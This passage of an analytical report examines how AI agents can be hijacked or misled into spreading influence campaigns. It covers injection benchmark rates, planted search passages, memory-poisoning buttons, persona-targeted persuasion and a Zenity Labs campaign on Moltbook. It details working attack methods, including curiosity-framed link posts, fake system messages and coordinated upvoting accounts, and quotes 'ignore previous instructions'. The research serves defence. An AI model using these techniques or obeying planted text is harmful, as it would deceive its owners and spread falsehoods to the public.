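An attack success rate of either 1.4% or 93.6% would thus be accurate for the same agent. The detector also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when it wasn't under attack, from 98% to 91%.

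Attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a message, succeeded less often than attacks that only had to alter the agent's answer. The success rates were 8% and 41% against Sonnet 5, and 29% and 81% against GPT-5.5. Posting or voting changes something, so the lower rates are the better guide to hijacking. When attacks that changed something succeeded against the agent with the detector, it still completed the owner's task in 182 of 194 cases, and in those 182 an owner who checked only whether the task was done would have noticed nothing wrong.

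The rates Wang and Saxena gathered from other studies follow a similar pattern. In a benchmark called LivePI, indirect injection succeeded in 10.7% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2% against GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks that researchers refined and then transferred succeeded in 63.3% of cases against GPT-5.4 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. Wang and Saxena treat these rates as rough indicators because a real product's rules and tool limits may lower them.

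Chen and colleagues tested whether models from September 2026 follow attacks that they recognise. They asked each model whether a page contained an attack and, separately, had it carry out a task on the same page. GPT-6 Astra recognised the attack but still followed it on 1.6% of pages, Claude Fable 5.1 on 12.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 on 15.8%. These figures exclude pages where a model followed an attack it had failed to recognise, but they include any movement toward the planted instruction, even an attempt that could not have worked. The researchers had also told the agents not to pause for confirmation. The differences between the models are therefore more informative than the percentages.

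### What a low rate means to a campaign

Suppose a thief wants one company's customer list, and each attack on the company's agent has a 1% chance of success. If the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The thief needs that particular agent to fail, and every attack risks alerting the company.

A success rate that looks reassuringly low in a test could still be useful to a campaign if many agents read the text. If 200,000 agents that can post read a thread, and each has a 0.5% chance of obeying a comment in it, the organiser can expect about 1,000 unwanted posts from that one comment. It doesn't matter to the organiser which agents obey, and the other 199,000 don't harm the campaign unless one of their owners reports the comment. The number of posts could grow if more agents read the first 1,000.

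Both calculations depend on assumptions that the experiments contradict. If each of the 64 attempts in *BrowseSafe++* had been independent and as likely to succeed as the first, attacks would eventually have worked on about 73% of tasks against Sonnet 5. They worked on 31%, presumably because almost no wording works on some tasks. Against GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives 27%, but attacks worked on 65% of tasks because the attacking models learned from their failures.

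Agents reading the same thread are not independent either, since many run on the same few models. At the extremes, a success rate of 0.5% could mean that each agent independently obeys one comment in 200, or that one comment in 200 works on every agent and the rest work on none. The average is 1,000 posts per comment in both cases, but in the second, most comments produce no posts and one in 200 produces 200,000.

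The evidence suggests that failures cluster across models. In TRAP, 20% of all the planted texts worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but 90% of those that had already worked on GPT-5 did. In *BrowseSafe++*, attackers beat all seven agents on 28% of tasks, more than twice the 12% expected if the agents failed independently. Wang and Saxena cite a comparison of more than 350 language models which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

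Clustering helps an organiser who tests first, because a comment that works on one copy of a popular agent will probably work on many others. It also means the agent's developer may be able to fix every copy with a single update.

### How few tests involve spreading anything

Unusually, 32,187 of the 38,675 attacked pages in *BrowseSafe++* carry instructions that attackers had planted on live websites, which a deployed browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. Chen and colleagues classify 270 of the attacks as spam or broadcast and 52 as spreading phishing links, together less than 1% of the total. In their separate classification by goal, 143 of the same attacks aim at propagation and 1,209 at misinformation, compared with 6,887 that try to extract data and 16,707 that seek some other unauthorised action.

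That last group could include unwanted posts or votes, so 143 may be too low a count. The collection also comes only from pages that one agent visited and automated checks flagged as suspicious, and it would exclude a false story that contained no instruction. Even so, attackers seem to have put little effort into making agents spread content, although they often wrote in places a campaign would use. Of the attacked pages, 5,326 are forums and 947 are social feeds.

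Researchers have done little testing of whether agents can be hijacked to spread influence campaigns. Five of WASP's 21 attacker goals are actions a campaign would want: publishing a new post, downvoting a post, sending a private message and leaving a hostile comment (two goals). WASP's headline rates combine these five with goals involving theft and sabotage. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the scenarios in Gray Swan's recurring competition as involving stolen data, destroyed data, compromised systems and unintended payments.

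*Invisible Ink Threats* (2026) comes closer, with a category called Send that includes attacks on the workplace chat platform RocketChat. In that category, GPT-5 mini followed every planted instruction, whether the owner's request was vague or specific. Two other models were more vulnerable when the request was specific, the reverse of the usual pattern. *RedTeamCUA* also recorded its highest success rates on RocketChat. Two benchmarks are limited evidence, but they give no sign that agents are more careful with messages than with other actions.

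Tests built around theft show that text on a page can make an agent use its owner's account for a stranger's purpose, but they are a poor guide to how often an agent would share or endorse a political story. That rate could be higher than in the theft tests, since safeguards against theft may not react to a news article. It could also be lower, because many of the most successful attacks present the unwanted action as a necessary step in the owner's task. An attacker can plausibly claim that the agent must clear an access review before exporting data, but would struggle to pass off endorsing a candidate for mayor as part of summarising a thread.

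*Who Pays the Price?* criticises security benchmarks for measuring whether an attack is technically possible while neglecting how its harm falls on different people. An agent that gives away a password usually harms its owner. If it shares a false story about a candidate, the owner may be embarrassed, but most of the harm falls on the candidate and on the people who believe the story.

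## How agents come to repeat planted claims and follow a faked consensus

The newsletter's agent in the mayoral example can spread a campaign's story without any planted instruction if it finds the planted claims and accepts the story as true and popular.

### From search results to a summary

To write its morning post, the agent sends a query to a search tool, which returns text from a handful of pages. The model reads that text along with the owner's request and summarises what the pages seem to agree on. It can compare the pages with one another and with what it learned in training, but neither comparison helps much if the organiser wrote most of the pages and invented the story after the model was trained.

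Developers give models search tools partly to make them rely on real sources instead of making things up. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, point out that this reliance also makes an agent easier to mislead. They built a program called Potemkin that sits between an agent and its tools and alters what the tools return. In one set of tests, five agents judged claims from a fact-checking dataset after reading ten retrieved passages, including one, three or five false ones written by Google's Gemini 2.5. The researchers measured the share of verdicts that were wrong, excluding cases where the agent declined to give one.

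| Model | No planted passages | 1 in 10 planted | 3 in 10 planted | 5 in 10 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0% | 29.3% | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 37.3% | 54.7% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.4% | 33.3% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7% | 34.7% | 50.7% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.8% | 71.1% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| All five | 7.9% | 40.2% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

One planted passage among ten raised the average error rate from about 8% to 40%. Three raised it to 56%, and five added little more, so an organiser would not need to fill the page of search results. But a real organiser would first have to get a page into the results, a step Potemkin skipped by inserting the passages directly.

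False passages also misled the agents more often when written in the flat tone of a news agency (55% of the time) than in a formal style full of citations and statistics (42%) or as hedged, informal rumour (37%). Zhan and colleagues think training has made models discount text that is obviously meant to persuade, but not text that sounds neutral. If so, websites that imitate local news outlets are well suited to misleading agents.

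The agents rejected 14.5% of true claims phrased with words like "suggest", compared with 6.8% of the same claims phrased with words like "prove". Cautious wording made no clear difference to how often they accepted false claims. An agent might therefore give less weight to a careful reporter who writes that records "appear to" clear the candidate than to a fake site that flatly accuses him.

All five models date from 2024, and the agents only gave verdicts and did not publish anything.

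### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to plant claims for AI systems is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that they published 3.6 million articles in 2024. In February 2025 it warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

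A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers. In its report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, NewsGuard argues that publishing the claims in dozens of languages makes them look more credible and widespread to AI models. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst also found links to the network in places with better reputations. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes links cited as sources in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to posts.

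*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, disputes both NewsGuard's figure and its explanation. On one day in April 2025, researchers in Manchester and Bern put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. The answers that cited Pravda were replies to narrow questions. Fourteen were replies to questions taken from NewsGuard's report, and 20 were replies to questions the researchers had written to match details found only in Pravda articles, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia.

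The researchers blame data voids, which are topics that reliable sources have barely covered, so searches return whatever else exists. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, choosing obscure ones designed to get past safeguards, and failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. They call their own small study preliminary. Gemini's results differed from the study's average, with 13.5% of its answers supporting false claims.

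Of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda link, four used it to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation outlet, but about a third of them presented it as part of a set of conflicting reports. Such an answer counts as a success in a test of accuracy, but it might also serve the campaign. If the newsletter's agent writes that reports conflict over whether the candidate took a developer's money, the accusation still reaches every subscriber.

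The two explanations are compatible, as Riddle, a site that covers Russian politics, has argued. A data void explains why a chatbot relied on a Pravda article, but someone still had to publish the article. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states deliberately target such voids. According to Lawfare, the Russian campaign Storm-1516 passes its stories through so many fringe outlets that they eventually reach the search results AI systems draw on.

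An organiser can also create a void by inventing something. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from China in which paid services filled the web with promotional articles about a smart wristband that did not exist. Several AI assistants then recommended it as a top choice. Nobody had contradicted the articles because there was no product to review. A new accusation against a small-town candidate is in a similar position until a local reporter looks into it.

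Planted articles can reach a model through its training data or through a search. Developers can filter the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes an open language model, reports that the model's developers removed the Pravda network's domains from its training text. Such a filter does not block pages that the finished model finds by searching, and search is the faster route for a campaign aimed at an election a few weeks away.

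More recent chatbots do better, at least on famous falsehoods. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every chatbot caught the false premise. But the shelling of a famous monastery is widely covered, which makes it nearly the opposite of a data void. The test also did not examine agents, and one that runs a single quick search before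 posting may behave more like the search summaries than like a chatbot.

### Preferences planted in memory

A preference planted in an agent's memory can affect its later answers, whereas a planted claim has to be in the search results on the day the agent looks. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were already trying to plant such preferences in AI assistants' memories through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites.

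A button on a web page can link to the visitor's own assistant and open it with a request already typed in. The request is to summarize the page and remember the site as a trusted source, for example on cryptocurrency or health. If the assistant saves this, it may later treat it as the owner's own preference. Later sessions contain only a note that the owner trusts the site, which doesn't look like an attack.

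Microsoft's researchers checked AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All were real businesses promoting themselves, including one security vendor. Many probably did not write their own code, since Microsoft traced the practice to free tools advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

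These figures count attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many people clicked or how often an assistant saved the preference. It notes that the results varied between assistants and changed as companies added protections. In several cases, it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

None of the 50 requests was political, but Microsoft describes a hypothetical assistant that has stored one outlet as the most reliable news source and summarises the day's news from that outlet alone. The organiser of the mayoral campaign could put the same kind of button on one of its imitation news sites months before the election, while the site was still publishing harmless stories about roadworks. This would work only if the newsletter's owner clicked the button and the assistant it opened shared a memory with the agent that writes the posts. An owner who checks the assistant's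 saved memories can find the entry and delete it.

Many of the websites Microsoft found also have forums or comment sections. Microsoft warns that an assistant that has stored such a site as authoritative may give extra weight to anything a stranger writes there.

### Whether apparent popularity moves agents

The fake accounts argue about the mayoral story to make it look popular, which helps only if popularity affects what the agent does. Korgul and colleagues found that appealing to social proof was among the more effective ways to word a planted instruction. Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025) tested how social proof affects choices when there is no instruction to obey, in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (*npj Complexity*, November 2026).

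Five language models faced two sets of choices that people had made in an earlier study. In one set, the respondent picked an energy policy, or none, after reading about each policy's cost, timing and backers, and the percentage of peers who supported it. In the other, the respondent picked a messaging app after reading about its features and the percentage of friends already using it. The models answered in the role of each participant (277 for energy and 284 for apps), based on a short description of that person.

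Feng and colleagues used the answers to estimate each respondent's threshold, the share of others who must adopt something before the respondent does. Suppose an option is worth V to someone on its merits, doing nothing is worth U, and each percentage point of support from others adds b to the option's value. That person adopts the option once support passes (U − V) / b percent. If U exceeds V by 10, the threshold is 50% when b is 0.2, but only 20% for someone more easily swayed, with b at 0.5.

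All five models had lower thresholds than people in both experiments. In the energy experiment, peer support accounted for 13% of the weight in people's choices, compared with 51% for GPT-3.5, 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 24% for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5 mini was closest to people at 12%, but an extra point of support still affected its choices more than theirs, presumably because it also reacted more strongly to the policies' other features.

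The researchers then used the measured thresholds to simulate how far, though not how quickly, an option would spread through networks of friends. With GPT-3.5 agents in 20% of the positions and 1% of members adopting at the start, energy policies ended up with 1.14 times as much support, and messaging apps with 2.22 times as many users, as in a network of people only. The energy figure is more relevant to a campaign because that experiment was about political opinion, whereas a messaging app becomes more useful as friends join.

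These agents filled in a form that showed the level of support as a percentage. They did not post anything, nobody was trying to deceive them, and the simulated members could not tell people from machines.

An experiment from August 2026 seems to point the other way. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) describes a small artificial platform on which twelve agents with different personas wrote short posts over six rounds, voted on one another's posts and updated their own positions on questions such as whether to label AI content. In some trials, one hostile account argued for a side, and in others, four made the same argument in different words. In both cases, each agent saw exactly one hostile post per round from the second round on, so the four accounts had no more reach than the one.

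In the main group of models, the four hostile accounts moved the agents 0.06 points further than the single account did, on a scale from −3 to +3. In a group of larger models, they moved the agents 0.04 points less than the single account did. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero over the 448 trials, which also included runs without hostile accounts. Both groups contained only small open models, and every topic concerned platform policy.

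The two results are compatible because the agents saw different things. Feng and colleagues showed their agents a level of support. In Usman and Williamson's trials, no agent ever saw two hostile posts at once, let alone four accounts agreeing. Their experiment shows that a message gains little merely from coming from several accounts. Campaigns usually run many accounts so that they can appear together, but the experiment did not test what happens when an agent opens a thread and finds all fifty of a campaign's accounts there.

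Zhan and colleagues' agents did see several planted passages side by side. Increasing the number of passages from one to three made a clear difference, but adding two more made almost none. For the newsletter's agent, three imitation news sites may be about as useful to the organiser as thirty, unless the extra sites help the story reach the search results.

A single persistent agent can sway a small group of agents. Researchers at the German security institute CISPA studied networks in which one agent keeps arguing for its position through ordinary messages. In idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), the researcher Samira Abedini explains that this agent "neither takes control of the other agents nor changes their instructions". Her team found that the Friedkin-Johnsen model, an older model of human opinion, described the agents' behaviour surprisingly well. In its standard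 form, each member's new opinion is a mixture of its starting opinion and the average opinion of those it listens to, and stubbornness is the weight on the starting opinion. If one member is completely stubborn and the others are not stubborn at all, everyone who hears from that member, even indirectly, eventually adopts its view. If the others are somewhat stubborn, they settle between their starting opinions and that view.

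### Claims that outlast their source

An organiser's accounts may be deleted halfway through a campaign. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues tested whether a false claim persists among agents after its source is gone.

Yu and colleagues put six agents in a group, one of them a fabricator told to promote a false claim. The agents exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a simulated web. Any agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which the others could find. The 540 claims involved invented things, so the original web pages contained nothing about them. For each model, the researchers compared the acceptance rate when the model was asked about a claim alone with the rate among the five honest agents after ten rounds. The table shows six of the ten models.

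| Model | Accepted when asked alone | Accepted after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |

A model that nearly always rejects a claim in an ordinary test may accept it after reading messages and articles that support it. Agents accepted plausible claims most often, but 82% of the Qwen agents accepted even the claims designed to be impossible. Increasing the number of fabricators from one to five made little difference, raising acceptance by Qwen3-8B agents from 84.4% to 88.5%.

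In a separate test on two smaller models, the researchers removed the fabricator after the fifth round but left its articles on the web. Five rounds later, acceptance of the claim had changed by less than one percentage point. The agents may have kept accepting it because of the articles and their own memories.

Correcting the claim worked better than warning the agents in advance. A reminder to think independently lowered acceptance from 84.4% to 79.7%, and labelling the original pages as official lowered it to 83.4%. Adding articles that refuted the claim, after the fabricator had left, lowered acceptance to 57.1%. Sending a correction directly to every agent lowered it to 27.8%. On a real platform, someone would have to notice the claim and establish that it was false before correcting it.

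The experiment strongly favored the claim, because the simulated web held no contrary evidence and each agent searched for the claim's exact wording. These conditions are unusual on the web as a whole, but less so for an invented local scandal in its first few days.

### Arguments that fit the agent's persona

Many owners tell their agents about themselves, and some products learn an owner's views from past conversations. An organiser could try to exploit this by writing for agents already inclined to agree with the campaign.

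*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that helps. The researchers created 3,309 agents, each playing a respondent to the 2024 General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans. Another agent held a 30-turn conversation with each of them. In "resonance" conversations it tried to make a belief that mattered to the persona more extreme, and in "persuasion" conversations it tried this with a belief that did not matter to the persona. In control conversations it discussed the same belief neutrally. Every five turns, the researchers asked the persona how important the belief was, how it felt about supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would accept violent protest or go to war for the belief.

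Both approaches made the answers more extreme than in the control conversations, and resonance had the larger effect on all six measures. Its effect also spread to a related belief, while an unrelated one stayed fairly stable. No single tactic, such as flattery or unverified claims, worked best on every measure.

"Radicalization" is a strong word for some of these results, since the important beliefs included the idea that time outdoors is good for people, and the unimportant ones included a preference for mountains over beaches. The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, though two other open models gave similar results. Some personas dropped their role and said they were a neutral AI with no money to give, and rewording the question about war changed the answers. Agents also normally give a comment far less attention than they would give a 30-turn private conversation.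 The most useful finding for a campaign is therefore that it would probably have more success with agents whose owners already dislike the candidate than with trying to convert the rest.

### What simulated personas can show

Several of these experiments asked a language model to play a person. Such studies can mislead because models imitate people poorly and because groups of models change their positions even when nobody is campaigning.

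Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, compared simulated respondents with the people they were meant to imitate, in three surveys about misinformation on health, climate change and the politics of the pandemic. The surveys asked people whether they believed various false claims and whether they would share them. Belief and sharing are related but separate, since people also share things to amuse their friends or to show which side they are on. On a scale where 1 means that belief and sharing rise in perfect step, the figures ranged from 0.34 to 0.61 for people and from 0.74 to 0.96 for simulated respondents.

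The simulated respondents were also too predictable. A statistical model that used a person's background, attitudes and social ties explained 4% to 23% of the variation in real people's answers, but 58% to 87% in the simulated ones. The simulated answers depended heavily on attitudes such as trust in science and hardly at all on whom the person talked to, which did help predict the real answers. A simulation built from such personas would be a bad guide to how the mayoral story spreads among the town's residents, because that depends largely on who knows whom.

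The same bias matters less when the question is how agents behave, because an agent that posts on its owner's behalf, with a description of the owner in its instructions, is itself a language model playing a persona. If such agents share what they accept as true more readily than people do, that tendency is part of how the agents behave and may be a reason to worry about them.

The other difficulty is that opinions can drift without any campaign, which affects studies of agents as well. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026) ran networks of 30 agents with and without campaigns on eight claims. Without a campaign, average opinion still moved by up to 0.15 on a scale from −1 to +1, generally toward rejecting false claims and accepting well-supported ones. Opinions also became more alike on every topic. On the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, drift made up about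 two fifths of the total change when two campaigns competed. Without the no-campaign comparison, researchers would have attributed all of that change to the campaigns.

Nasim and Fay assigned Claude Sonnet 5 to write campaign messages for each side, but 97% of the messages meant to support the autism claim argued against it. An organiser who runs agents on such a model could meet the same refusals. The model has no such reason to refuse when an agent relays the claim, because the agent takes the claim to be true.

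On the three claims that experts still dispute, such as whether remote work lowers productivity, the opposing campaigns moved opinion in opposite directions. On the false and well-supported claims, opinion followed the evidence whichever side was campaigning, partly because of those refusals. The models' training had covered each of those subjects in some depth, but it would not have covered an invented payment to a candidate for mayor.

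## What happened on Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook is a Reddit-style site where AI agents post, comment and vote in topic forums called submolts, while people may only watch. Matt Schlicht opened the site on January 28, 2026, and says an AI assistant wrote all of its code. Researchers could observe other people's agents reading strangers' posts there, outside a laboratory, and one security company ran a harmless influence campaign on the site.

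Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant built by Peter Steinberger, which owners often connect to their email and files. To sign an agent up for Moltbook, its owner sends it a link to a skill, a file of written instructions. The agent follows the instructions to register an account and sends its owner a link to claim it, and the owner confirms the claim by posting on X.

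### A check every 30 minutes

OpenClaw's heartbeat feature wakes the model on a schedule to deal with anything that needs attention. By default, it runs every 30 minutes, or every hour with some Anthropic logins. Moltbook's skill includes instructions for agents to add the site to this routine. At launch, the suggested interval between visits was four hours or more, according to Willison (2026) in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. A later version of the skill, in ClawHub's *Molt Skills*, shortened the interval to 30 minutes.

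On each visit, the agent downloads a file from Moltbook and follows it. According to Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, in the site's first weeks the file contained instructions to check private messages every time and to look at the feed every few hours or whenever the agent was curious. It also included ready-made commands for fetching the 15 newest posts. Zenity Labs says agents ran these commands at every heartbeat by default, but some agents probably read the site less often, since the file described its schedule as a reminder and not a rule.

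The heartbeat makes a Moltbook agent come back by itself and read whatever is new, whereas the attack that made Atlas message a user's WhatsApp contacts needed the user to open the right thread and make the right request. The agent can also reply or vote without approval. An automated review on ClawHub, a directory of OpenClaw skills, includes a warning that the agent may take public actions its owner never checks. Willison also noted that anyone who gained control of Moltbook could rewrite the file and so instruct every agent that follows it.

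Meta bought Moltbook on March 10, 2026, and the site is still running. In June it listed almost 2.9 million registered agents, of which 206,839 were verified. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. The studies of attacks and propaganda cover only the site's first five or six weeks, when it was much smaller.

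### A campaign with a harmless link

Zenity Labs wanted to find out how many agents were really active on Moltbook, where they were, and whether posts alone could make them act. Its researchers published posts that linked to their own page, which recorded each visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection and gives its rough location.

Getting agents to see the posts was the hardest part. The list of popular posts had hardly changed in more than two weeks, and the researchers estimated that a new post would need about 1,100 upvotes within a minute to reach the top ten. On the list of new posts, cryptocurrency spam arrived every few seconds and pushed other posts out of view. The researchers' estimates of how long a post stayed visible there ranged from less than a minute to ten minutes.

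The researchers wrote the first post by hand in the style of a prompt injection. It drew five upvotes, several comments and the first visits to their page. A reworded version drew no votes or comments, and they couldn't tell whether the wording or the timing had made the difference.

To separate the two, the researchers built a laboratory test. They saved copies of the list of new posts, replaced one post with a draft of their own, and had their agents read the copies instead of the live site. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 and on Claude Sonnet and Opus, which seemed popular with OpenClaw owners. For each draft, the researchers noted whether the agents ignored it, upvoted it, commented or opened the link.

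The agents largely ignored simple prompt injections. They skipped posts that looked like spam or pleas for engagement, and sometimes voted them down. Posts in languages other than English also did much worse. Stories that aroused curiosity worked, such as a post beginning "I audited the Agent Mesh. Here is what I found." Ending with an open question helped, as did mentioning subjects like agents' own settings and heartbeats, perhaps because those words were already in the agents' instructions.

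Zenity Labs gives no success rates for these tests, so the size of the differences is unknown. The differences are in the same direction as in Korgul and colleagues' experiments on web agents, where telling an agent to ignore its earlier instructions was the least successful trick.

For the live campaign, the researchers invented an "agent mesh", a project that would supposedly help agents coordinate. Software wrote a different post each time because Moltbook suspends accounts that repeat posts, and it posted from several accounts to get around the site's posting limits. The accounts also upvoted one another's posts. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from the researchers' accounts, and 19 comments from other agents.

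In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 IP addresses in more than 70 countries. The United States accounted for 468 of the addresses, and Germany was second with 72. Some agents also published their own variations of the posts.

### What the visits measure

Zenity Labs describes the visitors as more than 1,000 unique agents, but it counted IP addresses, which may not match the number of agents. Several agents in one office or data centre can share an address, and a single agent's address can change during the week. Some visitors could also have been people, since anyone can read Moltbook. The company's own conclusion refers only to hundreds of active agents.

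The researchers also can't calculate a success rate from the visits, because nobody knows how many agents read the posts without opening the link. They didn't publish ordinary posts with a link for comparison, so the live campaign doesn't show how much the storytelling increased visits.

The larger limitation for an influence campaign is that opening a link does not mean endorsing it. Owners send their agents to Moltbook to browse, so an agent that opens an interesting link is still doing what its owner sent it to do.

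The visit is useful to an organiser because the agent reads the linked page. In the mayoral example, the organiser could post "I went through our town's planning records, and here is what I found", with a link to one of the imitation news sites. The campaign on Moltbook suggests that some agents would open the link. The researchers did not test whether those agents would accept the accusation and repeat it elsewhere.

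The republished posts come closer to what an organiser wants, since they carried the message further without further effort from the people who started it. Zenity Labs links to three examples but gives no total, so readers can't work out how many copies each post produced. It is also unclear who decided to copy them. An owner can tell an OpenClaw agent exactly what to publish, and a spammer who saw a post doing well had a reason to copy it.

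### What the posts contained

Three studies have sorted much larger numbers of Moltbook posts into categories. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) looked for attacks on agents. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs) looked for harmful posts of any kind. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) looked for political propaganda.

| Study | Material | How the researchers sorted it | Checks by people |
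|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments, January 28 to February 5 | Keywords and text patterns | None described |
| *When Agents Talk* | 228,684 posts, January 28 to February 13 | A language model, in two steps | About 400 posts, plus a review of those flagged as malicious |
| Jose and colleagues | 673,127 posts and 879,606 comments, collected up to March 5 | GPT-4o-mini, answering two yes-or-no questions | 800 posts, each labelled by two experts |

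The studies are not independent, because their samples overlap and two of them use the same public archive. They also count different things, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

Zhang and colleagues found 15,915 attacks. They classed 61.5% as "API injection", aimed at the interfaces through which programs exchange commands, and 31.9% as social engineering, which works by persuasion. Only 3.7% were prompt injections. One typical social engineering post, titled "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains", used the language of liberation to encourage agents to break their safety rules.

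Pattern matching is quick, but it can't reliably distinguish an attack from a warning that quotes one, and Moltbook's agents discuss security a great deal. The totals also depend heavily on which patterns the researchers choose. Their attack detector found about 590 prompt injections, while a separate scan of the same posts and comments found 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents, including phrases such as "ignore previous instructions".

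A language model can take context into account, which should make the method in *When Agents Talk* better at this distinction. 10a Labs first had the model separate harmless posts from harmful ones, then had it divide the harmful ones into three classes. It classed 18.28% of all posts as harmful, but that figure consists mostly of one doubtful class:

| Class | What it covers | Share of all posts |
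|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | Flattery, appeals to fear, demands for obedience, anti-human rhetoric | 12.88% |
| Toxic | Insults, harassment and hate speech | 3.70% |
| Malicious | Scams, theft of passwords and keys, harmful commands | 1.48% |
| No class assigned | Harmful, but not sorted further | 0.22% |

When experts checked the labels, they disagreed with the model most often about manipulative posts, and 10a Labs warns that this class may be too broad. Agents on the site often argue about freedom and their human owners, so the model could easily label a melodramatic piece of philosophy as manipulative. The malicious class is more reliable because a security expert reviewed its posts, but it makes up only about a twelfth of the harmful posts.

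Some of these posts used fake system messages or direct orders to tell agents to upvote, follow or repost, which are actions an influence campaign would want. One wave of 1,884 posts imitated hidden system instructions and included fake commands for upvoting and following. The purpose was to gain standing on Moltbook, but an organiser could use the same format to promote a political story. 10a Labs studied what agents were exposed to and did not measure whether any obeyed.

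Jose and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini separately whether each post was political and whether it was propaganda. It labelled 2.5% of posts political, 6.3% propaganda, and 7,012 posts both, which was 1.0% of all posts and 42% of the political ones. Only 1,402 of the 93,714 agents had posted any political propaganda, and 50 of them produced 49% of it. More than half of it appeared in Moltbook's general forum, which also held most posts of every kind. A few small forums consisted largely of political propaganda, including "26elections", where it made up 82% of posts.

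This is the best-checked of the three classifications. The researchers compared the labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. On propaganda, the model scored 0.64 with one expert and 0.67 with the other, while the experts scored 0.66 with each other, so the model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. But because this category is so rare, even a low error rate could account for a large share of the cases. If the model wrongly gave both labels to one ordinary post in 200, that would produce about 3,300 false cases, almost half of the total.

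The definition of propaganda leaves a different gap in the count. A post counted only if it used recognisable persuasion techniques, such as slogans or appeals to fear, and the model had to exclude anything mainly informational. A false report about a mayoral candidate in the flat tone of a news agency would probably not have been counted, although Zhan and colleagues found that false passages in that tone misled agents most often. The other two studies have a similar gap. They looked for commands, threats and pressure, but the posts that worked best in the laboratory test were curious stories with a link. The counts may therefore include many posts that agents ignored and miss some that would have influenced them.

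### How other agents responded

Zhang and colleagues classed 4.9% of the replies to attack posts as compliant and 7.5% as defensive, meaning that the agent warned others or reported the post. Another 17.0% discussed the attack as a philosophical topic, and most of the rest were neutral. Defensive replies were more common than compliant ones, but the researchers are more worried by the philosophical replies. They think the training that makes models thoughtful in conversation may also lead them to treat a hostile post as an interesting idea.

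These percentages describe what agents wrote, not what they did. An agent can reply "I'm in" and do nothing, or obey without replying. If the bakery's agent reposted the article, that would show it had obeyed, whatever it wrote in the comments.

The ten most active agents wrote almost half of the 345,580 comments. More than half of all comments were exact copies of a template, one of which appeared 10,637 times. If those ten agents happened to use neutral templates, the replies would look calm regardless of how the other 27,000 agents reacted.

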